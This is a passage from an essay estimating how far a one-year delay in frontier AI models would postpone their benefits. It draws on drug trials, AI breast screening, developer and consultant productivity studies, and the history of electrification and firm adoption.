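The design work took about a third of the typical 4.5 years, but the trials that followed were no faster. Getting from the first volunteer to the start of phase 3 took four years and eight months, while phases 1 and 2 together usually take about four years.

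The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test whether the drug was safe. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of side effects in all the groups, although some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, according to MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

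Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people. The uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal, running from a gain of about 11 mL to a gain of 186 mL for the drug and from a loss of 116 mL to a gain of 76 mL for the placebo. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that patients live with for years. Other drugs for the disease have looked good at this stage and then failed. Pamrevlumab, for example, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a phase 2 trial of about 100 patients, but in 2023 it did no better than placebo in phase 3.

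Insilico began its phase 3 trial of rentosertib on 7 July 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the drug would be "the first and only of its kind" if it beat standard care and changed the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Phase 3 trials in this disease normally follow each patient for a year, and recruiting patients also takes time.

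Insilico planned to skip phase 2b, the larger trial that normally settles the dose, and go directly to phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This could save a year or more without any new model, but it raises the chance of finding out in an expensive trial what a cheaper one would have shown.

If Insilico had got its design software a year later, the drug's development since 2019 would probably have run about a year later too, unless the company had done part of the work by older methods. A delay in 2026 wouldn't have the same effect, because the molecule is finished and a more capable model can't shorten the time doctors need to see whether the drug is slowing the scarring in patients' lungs.

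### Strong drugs and slow outcomes

Amodei thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year, and the Covid vaccines show that this is possible. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on about 10 January 2020, and Moderna had settled its vaccine's design by 13 January. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, the phase 3 trial started on 27 July, and on 2 December Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. In that vaccine's main trial of about 43,000 people, 162 in the placebo group fell ill with Covid, compared with eight in the vaccine group.

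A strong effect did show up quickly, as Amodei would expect, but other things contributed at least as much to the speed. Years earlier, scientists had learned from related viruses how to hold the key protein in the right shape. Governments paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and regulators let trial phases overlap. The virus was also spreading so fast that, within months, enough people in the trial had caught it to show whether the vaccine worked. Designing Moderna's vaccine took a few days out of almost eleven months, so a better model in January 2020 could have saved at most those few days on that step. A better model in 2015 might have helped more, if it had brought forward the earlier discoveries.

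Ageing is at the other extreme. A trial might give a drug to half of a group of 10,000 people aged about 70, whose risk of dying is 2% a year and doubles every eight years. If the drug immediately halved that risk, about 50 treated people and 100 untreated people would die in the first year, which would be a clear result.

Now suppose the drug stopped ageing completely, so that the treated people's yearly risk of death stayed at 2%. In the first year, about 99 of them would die, compared with 103 of the untreated people, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After five years, the totals would be about 475 and 590, and the effect would be obvious. Even a drug this powerful would need a trial of several years to show that it worked, because its benefit builds up only as the untreated group gets older.

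Researchers could shorten trials of drugs that slow ageing if they had a blood test that reliably measured how fast someone was ageing. A better model might find such a test using stored samples from studies that have already followed people for decades. Regulators would still want evidence that a drug that improves the test result also makes people live longer, and at least the first such drug would probably need a trial long enough to measure survival.

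### From working software to routine screening

AI can also reach patients as software, which seems like it should take less time than a new drug. Breast screening is a good test of this because the AI already worked. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score, and a second radiologist read only the riskiest ones.

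Regulators had cleared an early version of Transpara by 2018. The MASAI trial enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its first safety results came out in August 2023. The full detection results followed in February 2025 and showed that screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The main result, the rate of interval cancers, came out only in January 2026, because the researchers had to follow everyone for two years to count the cancers found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which was enough to show that screening with AI was no worse.

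The trial's main result came almost eight years after the software was cleared and less than five years after the first woman enrolled. A better model could not have shortened the two-year follow-up. Some of the three years before enrolment might have been avoidable, since much of that time went to smaller studies, funding and planning.

Capio Sankt Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, was using AI to read mammograms in routine screening in 2023, before the trial ended. It used a different program and relied on evidence from a different study. Britain instead announced a new trial in February 2025, with almost 700,000 women. The same software can therefore help patients years earlier in one place than in another, depending on how much evidence the local health service wants.

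Newer versions of Transpara came out while MASAI was running. If each version had to repeat the trial, patients would get every improvement about five years late. If a health service accepts a comparison on stored mammograms instead, an improvement can go into use within weeks. Either check can start only when the software is ready, so a year's delay in the software delays its use by a year in both cases.

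### Changing the rules instead of the model

The US Food and Drug Administration has been shortening the process on its own. In April 2025 it set out a plan to replace animal tests of antibody drugs and some other medicines with computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue. In June 2025 it announced a voucher for drugs it considers national priorities, meant to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two. In February 2026 its leaders said the agency would by default require one good pivotal trial for approval, supported by other evidence, instead of the traditional two.

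Companies often ran those two trials side by side, so dropping one mostly saves money and reduces the number of patients needed. It saves time only when recruitment was slow. The quick reviews save about nine months for the drugs that qualify. A year of frontier progress is likely to save less time than that for most drugs now in development, and quick reviews depend more on reviewers than on chips. It is less certain that reviewers can do the same careful work in two months, particularly if AI leads to many more applications.

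### Three drugs and a one-year delay

We can use the typical durations to calculate the pass-through for drugs at different stages of development. Suppose all future models arrive a year later than they otherwise would, and call today year 0. The numbers about AI are assumptions.

**A drug entering phase 3 today** needs 2.5 years of trials and 1.5 years for review and launch, so patients get it in year 4. A new model might speed up the application, but it would be ready before the trial ended whether it came out in year 1 or year 2. Releasing the model a year earlier therefore doesn't get the drug to patients any sooner, so pass-through is 0.

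**A drug with a known target and no molecule.** With today's tools, designing it takes 18 months, as it did for rentosertib. A new model due in year 1 would make the rest of the design work three times as fast. On schedule, the molecule is ready after 14 months, and if the model is a year late, the chemists finish without it after 18. Animal tests, trials and review then take nine years in both cases, so patients wait four months longer. (If the chemists were working at the traditional pace of 4.5 years, they would lose eight months, because there would be more work left for the new model to speed up.)

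**A drug that needs a discovery only a future model could make.** Nobody knows what causes the disease, but a model due in year 4 could identify the cause within a year. Designing a molecule takes another six months, and the same nine years follow. Patients get the drug in year 14.5, or in year 15.5 if the model is a year late.

| Drug | Arrives on schedule | Arrives after a one-year delay | Pass-through |
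|---|---|---|---|
| Entering phase 3 | year 4 | year 4 | 0 |
| Known target, no molecule yet | year 10.2 | year 10.5 | 0.33 |
| Needs a future model's discovery | year 14.5 | year 15.5 | 1 |

Faster trials or reviews would not change the last column, because they come after the model's work, but they could make up for some of the time patients lose. Shortening the review by nine months would more than make up for the four months lost with the second drug, and would recover nine of the twelve months lost with the third. However, patients could have had the faster reviews without the delay.

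In this example, a one-year delay would have no visible effect on the number of new drugs for ten years. The first drugs affected would be those whose chemists had nearly finished anyway, and they would arrive a few months late. The full one-year loss would appear only later, in treatments for diseases that nobody yet understands.

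## How much more a newer model gives its users

In the drug examples, the time patients lost depended partly on how much faster chemists could work with a new model than with the tools they already had. Delays in office work and programming follow the same pattern. By the earlier rule for ordinary progress, getting the next model a year late sets someone who already uses AI back by about a month if the model would make them 10% faster, and by six months if it would double their pace.

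We can't tell which is closer to the truth from surveys of how many firms use AI, because they count users without measuring how much each model helps them. It would be better to give similar people different models and compare their results.

### Thirteen models, the same tasks

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested how AI models affected the work of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali, an economist at Yale, recruited most of them through an online research platform and turned away about 90% of applicants. He randomly gave each person one of 13 models or no AI. Each person then did a task from their own profession, such as correcting a junior analyst's report on Greece as a site for a textile factory. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7, and participants earned $15, or $30 if their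 grade was 5 or higher.

Merali estimates that people with any AI earned 81% more basic pay per minute, after adjusting for profession and task. The unadjusted averages in his tables show a 50% rise, from $0.98 to $1.47. Much of the increase must come from a few people who finished very quickly, because the average time fell by only 6%, which could be chance. Grades rose by 0.6 points.

To find out whether newer models helped more, he compared how long people took with the release dates of the models they used. Each year of model progress was associated with an 8% reduction in time. At that rate, if a model one year more advanced arrived a year late, a team working through a long backlog of such tasks would finish about a month late.

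Even this may exaggerate the gain from newer models. Merali included the people without AI in the comparison and gave them a release date of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If every model saved people the same 15% of their time, the people without AI would still sit at the left of the graph, slower than everyone else, so a line through all the points would slope downwards as if newer models saved more time.

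His results for quality suggest that this matters in practice. When people without AI are included, grades on analytical tasks seem to rise by almost 0.4 points for each year of model progress. Among people who used AI, grades didn't rise with the computing power used to train their model.

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to bigger training runs and 44% to better methods, such as improved data and model designs. Among AI users, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time. Training compute grew roughly sixfold a year over the period, so this comes to 4.8% a year. He subtracted that from a total of 8.3% and attributed the rest to methods. But the total includes people who didn't use AI, so the remainder may include some of the gain from using any AI at all. The compute estimate is also very uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything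 from 16% less time to 6% more for a tenfold increase.

The gains also varied by type of task. Merali calls a task agentic if it requires several steps in other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total pay per minute, including bonuses, by $1.58 on analytical tasks but only $0.34 on agentic ones. Each year of model progress cut the time taken by 10.7% on analytical tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones, though the agentic figure could be due to chance. When he also adjusted for people's backgrounds and skills, the figures were 10.5% and 9.6%, so it isn't clear that newer models help less with agentic tasks. The AI was a text-only chatbot with little access to other software, so people did the agentic tasks themselves rather than handing them to an agent.

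The best models did better on the analytical tasks without a person. When Merali had models do these tasks alone, grades rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged about 6. People with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. An employer could recover some of the lost quality with models already on sale by dividing the work differently between people and AI, which supports the argument that released models have a lot of unused capability.

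Translators gained more from larger models. In Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier experiment with the same main title, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in training compute made them 12.3% faster and improved their grades. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, who would therefore lose the most from a delay. If compute grew sixfold a year, the average translator would become about 10% faster each year, and so would again lose roughly a month from a year's delay.

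The models Merali tested with consultants and managers date from 2025 or earlier, so they are at least eight months older than GPT-6 Astra. Since then, the best models have gone from solving few of Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems to solving nearly all of them. Nobody knows whether an 8% yearly saving in office work would still hold after such a large improvement, particularly now that models can operate other software themselves.

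### More practice or better models?

One company's developers roughly doubled their output while the models were improving. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it becomes part of the product. The average active developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 a month by April 2026.

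To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching roughly 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically secure.

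This could mean that practice matters more than the model. But a developer who started in July 2025 had nine months of practice by April, and in that time Anthropic released three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The company's records don't show who used which model. He and colleagues checked whether output jumped after each release, then ran the same check on a made-up release date in August 2025. The fake release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use.

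Developers also used far more AI. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. If frontier training had stopped in July 2025, the company could still have bought more use of the models it had, but we can't tell from the study how much extra output that would have produced.

The researchers regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it let developers spend as much as they liked on AI. Even there, output rose by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, which could be chance. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company kept up mainly by automating reviews, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%.

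*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence that the models themselves matter. The study compared each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. One test followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The gain in their output fell at first and then levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025.

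Practice would normally produce a gradual rise, so the sudden rise suggests that the new model caused it. Among people who adopted an early programming assistant in 2022, when its model hardly changed for months, the gains didn't grow over time. But that assistant only completed lines of code, and there may be more to learn about directing an agent. The graph for Claude Code also ends in December 2025, a few weeks after Opus 4.5 appeared. Developers in the study were often most active just after getting a new tool, so some of the jump may have come from people trying out the new model.

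Better models may also lead people to use AI more. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of Cursor, another programming tool, in which people sent its agents 44% more messages per week after the new models of late 2025 arrived. If better models do increase use, then part of the gain from greater use at He's company would also have come later without the new models.

### From lines of code to software people use

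More code helps customers only if it becomes software they want. Demirer and colleagues measured this across three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that do an assigned task on their own. Their main result is a 180% rise in commits, which are saved batches of code changes. The last column of the table shows the pass-through rule applied to their results, assuming that developers already had autocomplete and that both kinds of agent arrived a year late.

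| What developers produced | Gain with autocomplete | Gain with agents as well | Lost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | about 1,630% | 9.7 months |
| Commits | 36% | 179% | 6.1 months |
| Pull requests | 11% | 148% | 6.6 months |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 53% | 3.1 months |
| Releases | 10% | 30% | 1.9 months |

A developer would therefore reach a given number of commits about six months late, but a given number of published releases only two months late. These figures probably overstate the loss from delaying models alone, because agents also needed new software around the model, and companies could have kept building that software during a delay. People who adopted agents may also differ from those who adopted autocomplete three years earlier.

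The averages give equal weight to a developer who goes from one commit a week to two and a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Less active developers gained much more in percentage terms. For the most active quarter of developers, the gains in commits from all three kinds of tool total about 90%, half the headline figure.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. In Kording and Marinescu's simple formula, this corresponds to ρ = −3, which means that AI and human effort are even harder to substitute for each other than under the ρ = −1 used earlier. With equal weights, unlimited AI would raise output by only 26%. The GitHub model has more stages than that formula, but it also implies that faster coding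 adds less and less unless AI takes over the later stages too.

Customers have gained even less than the release figures suggest. The researchers looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that developers were publishing more new apps in most of them. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of them. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. A better model might produce apps people want if quality is the problem, but if people can't find new apps, it would mostly add more that go unnoticed. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where finding customers isn't a problem.

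### An older model in Nairobi

A clinic can get a substantial benefit from a model well behind the frontier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and decisions during the visit. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow one for advice the clinician could ignore, and a red one for a warning the clinician had to read before continuing.

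From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each clinic. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then graded the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

It is less clear whether patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference could be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls, and almost everyone who did was feeling better, so the tool had little room to improve the result. OpenAI also paid for the study, helped write it and selected the doctors who graded the visits.

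Penda chose GPT-4o largely because it was fast. Korom and colleagues write that the slower "thinking" models do better on hard medical questions, but Penda decided that speed mattered more, since advice is of little use once the clinician has told the patient what to do.

The product's design also mattered a great deal. An earlier version made clinicians press a button to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but in the first month, clinicians who could see its red warnings left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who couldn't. The AI group improved substantially only after Penda coached clinicians, showed them how they compared with their peers and asked respected colleagues to promote the tool. Penda could have done all of this work during a pause in frontier training.

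The trial didn't compare GPT-4o with a newer model, so it can't show how much a better model would add. Penda built AI Consult to make swapping models easy, so a better one might reach its clinicians quickly. Delaying that model would postpone any further improvement, but Penda would keep the existing reduction in errors.

### Benefits that begin at a threshold

All these studies average over work that people already do with AI, so they can miss benefits that appear only once a model is good enough, for instance when people no longer need to check its work.

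Suppose a task takes an employee an hour. An AI can do it almost instantly, but the employee spends 15 minutes checking the result and does the task from scratch if it is wrong. Each new model fails half as often as the last. The employer will stop the checks once a test confirms that fewer than one result in 50 is wrong.

| Share of results that are wrong | Employee's time per task | Saved compared with the previous model |
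|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39 minutes | – |
| 20% | 27 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10% | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2.5% | 16.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 1.25% | none | 16.5 minutes |

The sixth model's improvement over the fifth saves more time than any of the four earlier improvements did, though someone who had measured only the first five models would expect it to save less than a minute. If the sixth model arrives a year late, the employer goes on paying for 16.5 minutes of work per task for another year.

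The studies of professionals and developers could hardly have detected this kind of jump. Merali's participants had to hand in the work themselves, even when the model would have scored higher alone. On GitHub, the agents that worked independently couldn't publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of AI handling every stage. Some benefits also don't exist below the threshold. For example, mathematicians can't rely on an almost complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

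AI may be a long way from doing long tasks unsupervised. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that researchers often measure progress by the length of task an AI completes half the time, while unsupervised work needs far greater reliability. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's results fit a model in which an AI is equally likely to fail at any moment during a task. On that model, an AI that completes eight-hour tasks half the time can manage only seven-minute tasks if it has to succeed 99% of the time. The length of task it can complete would have to double about six times for it to do eight-hour tasks that reliably, which would take three and a half years at the average pace since 2019, though progress has been faster since 2024.

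Employers also have some choice over where the threshold lies. By April 2026, He's company was letting almost a third of pull requests through without human review, although its AI was far from perfect. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, but this measure can miss problems that build slowly, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Better checking software could lower the threshold further without a new model. A threshold is much harder to get around when the model has to discover something, because there may be nothing to check until it succeeds.

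Even a small chance of crossing a threshold can matter more than the measured trend. In the example, an employer using the fifth model would save 45 seconds per task if the sixth made fewer mistakes but still needed checking. A one-in-ten chance that the sixth needs no checking is worth an average of 99 seconds per task, more than twice as much.

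## How fast AI is adopted, and whether faster progress speeds adoption

An employer who could save hours with a new model still has to buy it, connect it to the firm's records and change how people work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Even if they are right, delaying a model also delays its benefits unless firms can do this slow work before the model arrives. Faster progress may also slow adoption, because a firm that expects a much better model next year has a reason not to commit to this year's.

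### Electric motors in old factories

In 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery. These figures come from the economic historian Paul David, as cited in the newsletter post *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared the slow spread of electric power with the disappointing productivity gains of the early computer age.

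David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to existing factories, which ran their machines from heavy turning shafts and belts. Owners had little reason to scrap a factory that still worked, so many just added a few large motors, each turning the shaft for a group of machines. The big gains came later, when owners gave every machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order the work required, and alter one department without stopping the others.

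Many owners did this only in the 1920s. By then electricity had become much cheaper, investors were willing to pay for new plants, and wages had risen sharply after mass immigration from Europe stopped. Electricity's share of factory power went from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year in that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for the previous three.

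The slow adoption of electric motors doesn't show how much a delay in the technology would have mattered. If engineers had developed the motor five years later, the surge of the 1920s might hardly have moved, because old factories would have worn out on the same dates and immigration would have stopped in the same year. But cheap electricity depended on larger power stations and longer transmission lines. If utilities had begun building those five years later too, the surge might also have come later.

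Electricity was not unusually slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this kind of analysis to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 51 years for the telephone, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet.

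These lags are the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The researchers infer the date of arrival from how the technology's use grew afterwards, and Fink and colleagues had to discard 43% of their estimates as implausible or too imprecise. The lags don't include the further years before most people have the technology. By this measure AI chatbots have almost no lag, since people in much of the world could use ChatGPT within months of its release. The delay that matters for AI comes afterwards, when people have the technology but haven't yet changed how they work.

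### Why productivity can fall first

Official statistics can give a misleading picture of that later stage. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that a firm adopting a major new technology has to redesign its processes, train its workers and develop new products. This work builds something valuable that statisticians mostly don't count as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees, who each produce one unit a month. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10%. Two years later the ten go back to their old jobs and the firm produces 115 units a month. Measured productivity has risen by 28% from its low point, although the firm produces only 15% more than when it started. The statistics understate the firm's productivity during the redesign and overstate its growth afterwards,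 which gives the curve its J shape.

In the 2021 version of the paper, the three economists estimate that counting this hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

If firms used a pause in frontier training to reorganise, their measured productivity might fall at first, and people might wrongly blame the pause. The lower output would still be a real loss to customers, who get nothing from the new process until it works.

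### Many users and few hours

By October 2025, less than three years after its release, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. People have taken up AI faster in their own time than at work. Between August 2024 and November 2025, the share of American adults who used generative AI outside work rose from 36% to 50%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The share of workers who used it in their jobs rose from 33% to 41%.

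Among firms, use looks much lower. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, and about 18% said yes. Most of the rise came from the new wording, so a chart that joined the two series would misleadingly show AI use almost doubling within weeks.

Answers to the new question show steady growth. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December to May. The share had reached 24.6% by early October, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied based on the survey. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in about three more years.

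Small firms dominate this count because every firm counts equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that the share around the end of 2025 was 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. The software developer Simon Willison showed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the share among firms with at least 250 employees had reached 40.7% by October.

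None of these figures measure how much a firm uses AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

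Small businesses show a similar gap between using AI and changing how they work. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had been through the bank's training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who sought out such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most.

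Signing up for a chatbot takes little effort, and someone who uses it once a week counts as a user. The effect on output depends on how many people use AI, how much of their work they use it for, and how much it helps. If firms with 40% of all workers use AI for a tenth of their work, and it cuts the time for that work by a quarter, the saving across the economy is 1%. If all three figures doubled, the saving would be 8%, so the effect could become large even if it is small now.

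The executives in Yotzov's survey expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. US output per hour has grown by an average of about 2% a year since the 1940s, and the quarterly figures often swing by more than that. Even if the executives are right, the effect will take years to stand out in national statistics and will then be hard to separate from other changes.

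### Whether the lag starts again with each model

A firm that spends years adapting to today's AI models may have to repeat some of that work when better ones arrive. Suppose adoption takes four years. The firm spends the first three organizing its records, training managers and deciding who is responsible when an AI makes a mistake, and the fourth fitting and testing one particular model. If the next model arrives a year later, the firm may have to redo the fitting and testing.

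| Firm | In use if the model is on time | In use if it is a year late | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the general work today, and all of it carries over | year 4 | year 4 | 0 |
| Has already finished the general work | year 2 | year 3 | 1 |
| Must do all four years' work again for each model | year 5 | year 6 | 1 |

If preparation carries over to later models, a short delay in a model's release doesn't affect a firm that is still preparing to use it. But a one-year delay holds back a firm that is ready for the full year, because the model is all it lacks. The surveys suggest that most firms have barely started preparing, so a delay now would hurt fewer of them than the same delay in five years, when more will be ready.

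Mobile phone networks are an encouraging precedent for carry-over from one generation of a technology to the next. Fink and colleagues put the average lag at 8 years for 2G, the second generation of mobile networks, 7 for 3G and only 2 for 4G. Operators could put new equipment on their existing masts, and they already had customers with phones. But these figures are based on how many people lived within range of a network, so they show how fast operators built the networks, not how soon people found good uses for them.

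Electrification is a less encouraging example. Factory owners who had attached large electric motors to their old shafts had learned something about electricity and had a power supply, but they still had to rearrange or replace the factory to get the full benefit of a motor on each machine. A company that builds complicated procedures around one AI model's weaknesses could end up in a similar position.

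The best evidence on AI itself comes from programming. Developers who had used Claude Code for months on GitHub increased their output sharply within weeks of the release of Opus 4.5, so they didn't have to start again with the new model. But programmers can switch models with very little effort, so firms in other fields may have more to redo when they switch.

The owners in Goldman Sachs's programme have also started using AI for more demanding work. Among those who used AI, the share who applied it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share who used it to write marketing material fell from 74% to 65%. They may have built on what they learned from the easier task, or they may just have got models they could trust with numbers.

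How much of the work of adopting one model carries over to the next also depends on who has to approve the new model. Penda Health can easily swap the model in its tool for clinicians, but if a regulator demands a new trial for every version of a breast-screening program, the delay for trials starts again each time.

### Waiting for a better model

Firms decide when to adopt AI partly based on what they expect from future models. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy today's AI fully, run a small pilot, or wait. If it pilots or waits, it sees how good the next model is before deciding whether to deploy.

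The firm's gain in each period is its readiness multiplied by the quality of the AI it uses. Tewari illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Today's model has a quality of 1, the firm's readiness is 0.8, and full deployment costs 2, which the firm can't get back. Deploying raises its readiness to 1.0 for the next period. A pilot costs 0.12 and produces nothing immediately, but it raises readiness to 1.2.

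A firm that deploys now may not get the full benefit of the next model, because it has built its system around the old one. Suppose it captures 70% of any improvement. If it expects the next model to raise quality from 1 to 2.4, it expects its own system to reach 1 + 0.7 × 1.4, or 1.98. Deploying gains the firm 0.8 now, costs it 2, and is expected to gain it 1.98 later, discounted by 5%, so it is worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.98, or 0.68. A pilot is worth slightly more, 0.73.

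| Expected quality of next model | Value of deploying now | Value of a pilot | Value of waiting | Capture needed to make deploying now best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 66% |
| 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 73% |

The firm deploys immediately if it expects modest or fairly fast progress, but runs a pilot if it expects very fast progress. As the last column shows, somewhat faster progress strengthens the case for deploying now, because the installed system will improve, but much faster progress weakens that case.

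Faster expected progress favours the pilot over deploying now when (the firm's readiness after a pilot × the chance that it will want to deploy later) is greater than (its readiness after deploying now × the share of the improvement that its system would capture). With these numbers, the chance of wanting to deploy later must be above 58%.

Several things would reverse the effect. The firm could design its system so that the model is easy to replace, and with a capture of 90% it would deploy now in all three cases. It might also learn more from real use than from a pilot, or gain so much from today's model that waiting makes no sense. In the last row, a firm that expected to lose even 0.05 to rivals by entering the market later would deploy at once. A firm that can rent a model by the month and cancel has no large irreversible cost, which is probably why chatbots spread so easily.

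By contrast, a firm that captures only 20% of improvements waits if it expects a quality of 1.4, but starts a pilot if it expects 1.8 or 2.4. So in the same model, faster progress can bring forward a firm's first step and delay its final one.

Where the effect holds, slowing frontier development would lead some firms to commit sooner, so people would get some of the benefits of existing models earlier. Customers would not necessarily gain overall, though. In the last row, a firm that deploys now produces gains of 0.8 in the first period and 1.98 in the second. A firm that runs a pilot produces nothing in the first period and, if the next model is as good as expected, 2.88 in the second.

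A pause would have this effect only if firms expected it to last. Tewari shows that greater uncertainty about the next model makes piloting and waiting more attractive without changing the expected value of deploying now. A year's pause with a fixed end date might therefore persuade firms to stop waiting, but one that could end whenever safety work reached a milestone might not, because a much better model could still be only a month away.

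There is little direct evidence that firms wait for this reason. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI and business software, cites a 2026 study in which Gandhi and colleagues found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. They interpreted the cuts as a sign that uncertainty had made waiting more valuable. The exposed firms could also have expected to need less office space and equipment, or feared that AI would take their customers.

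The newer surveys also leave it unclear whether expecting faster progress makes firms wait to adopt AI. Models improved very quickly during 2026, yet the share of firms using AI kept rising, and Willison's chart shows the same for firms with at least 250 employees. This counts against a strong waiting effect. But the Census question counts a pilot as use, so many firms could have been piloting AI while they put off a larger commitment. The small businesses that use AI without fully integrating it fit Tewari's account, but they could also just be slow. A better test would be to follow individual projects and check whether firms that expect faster progress take longer to move from pilot to full use than similar firms that don't.

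### Refusing an upgrade

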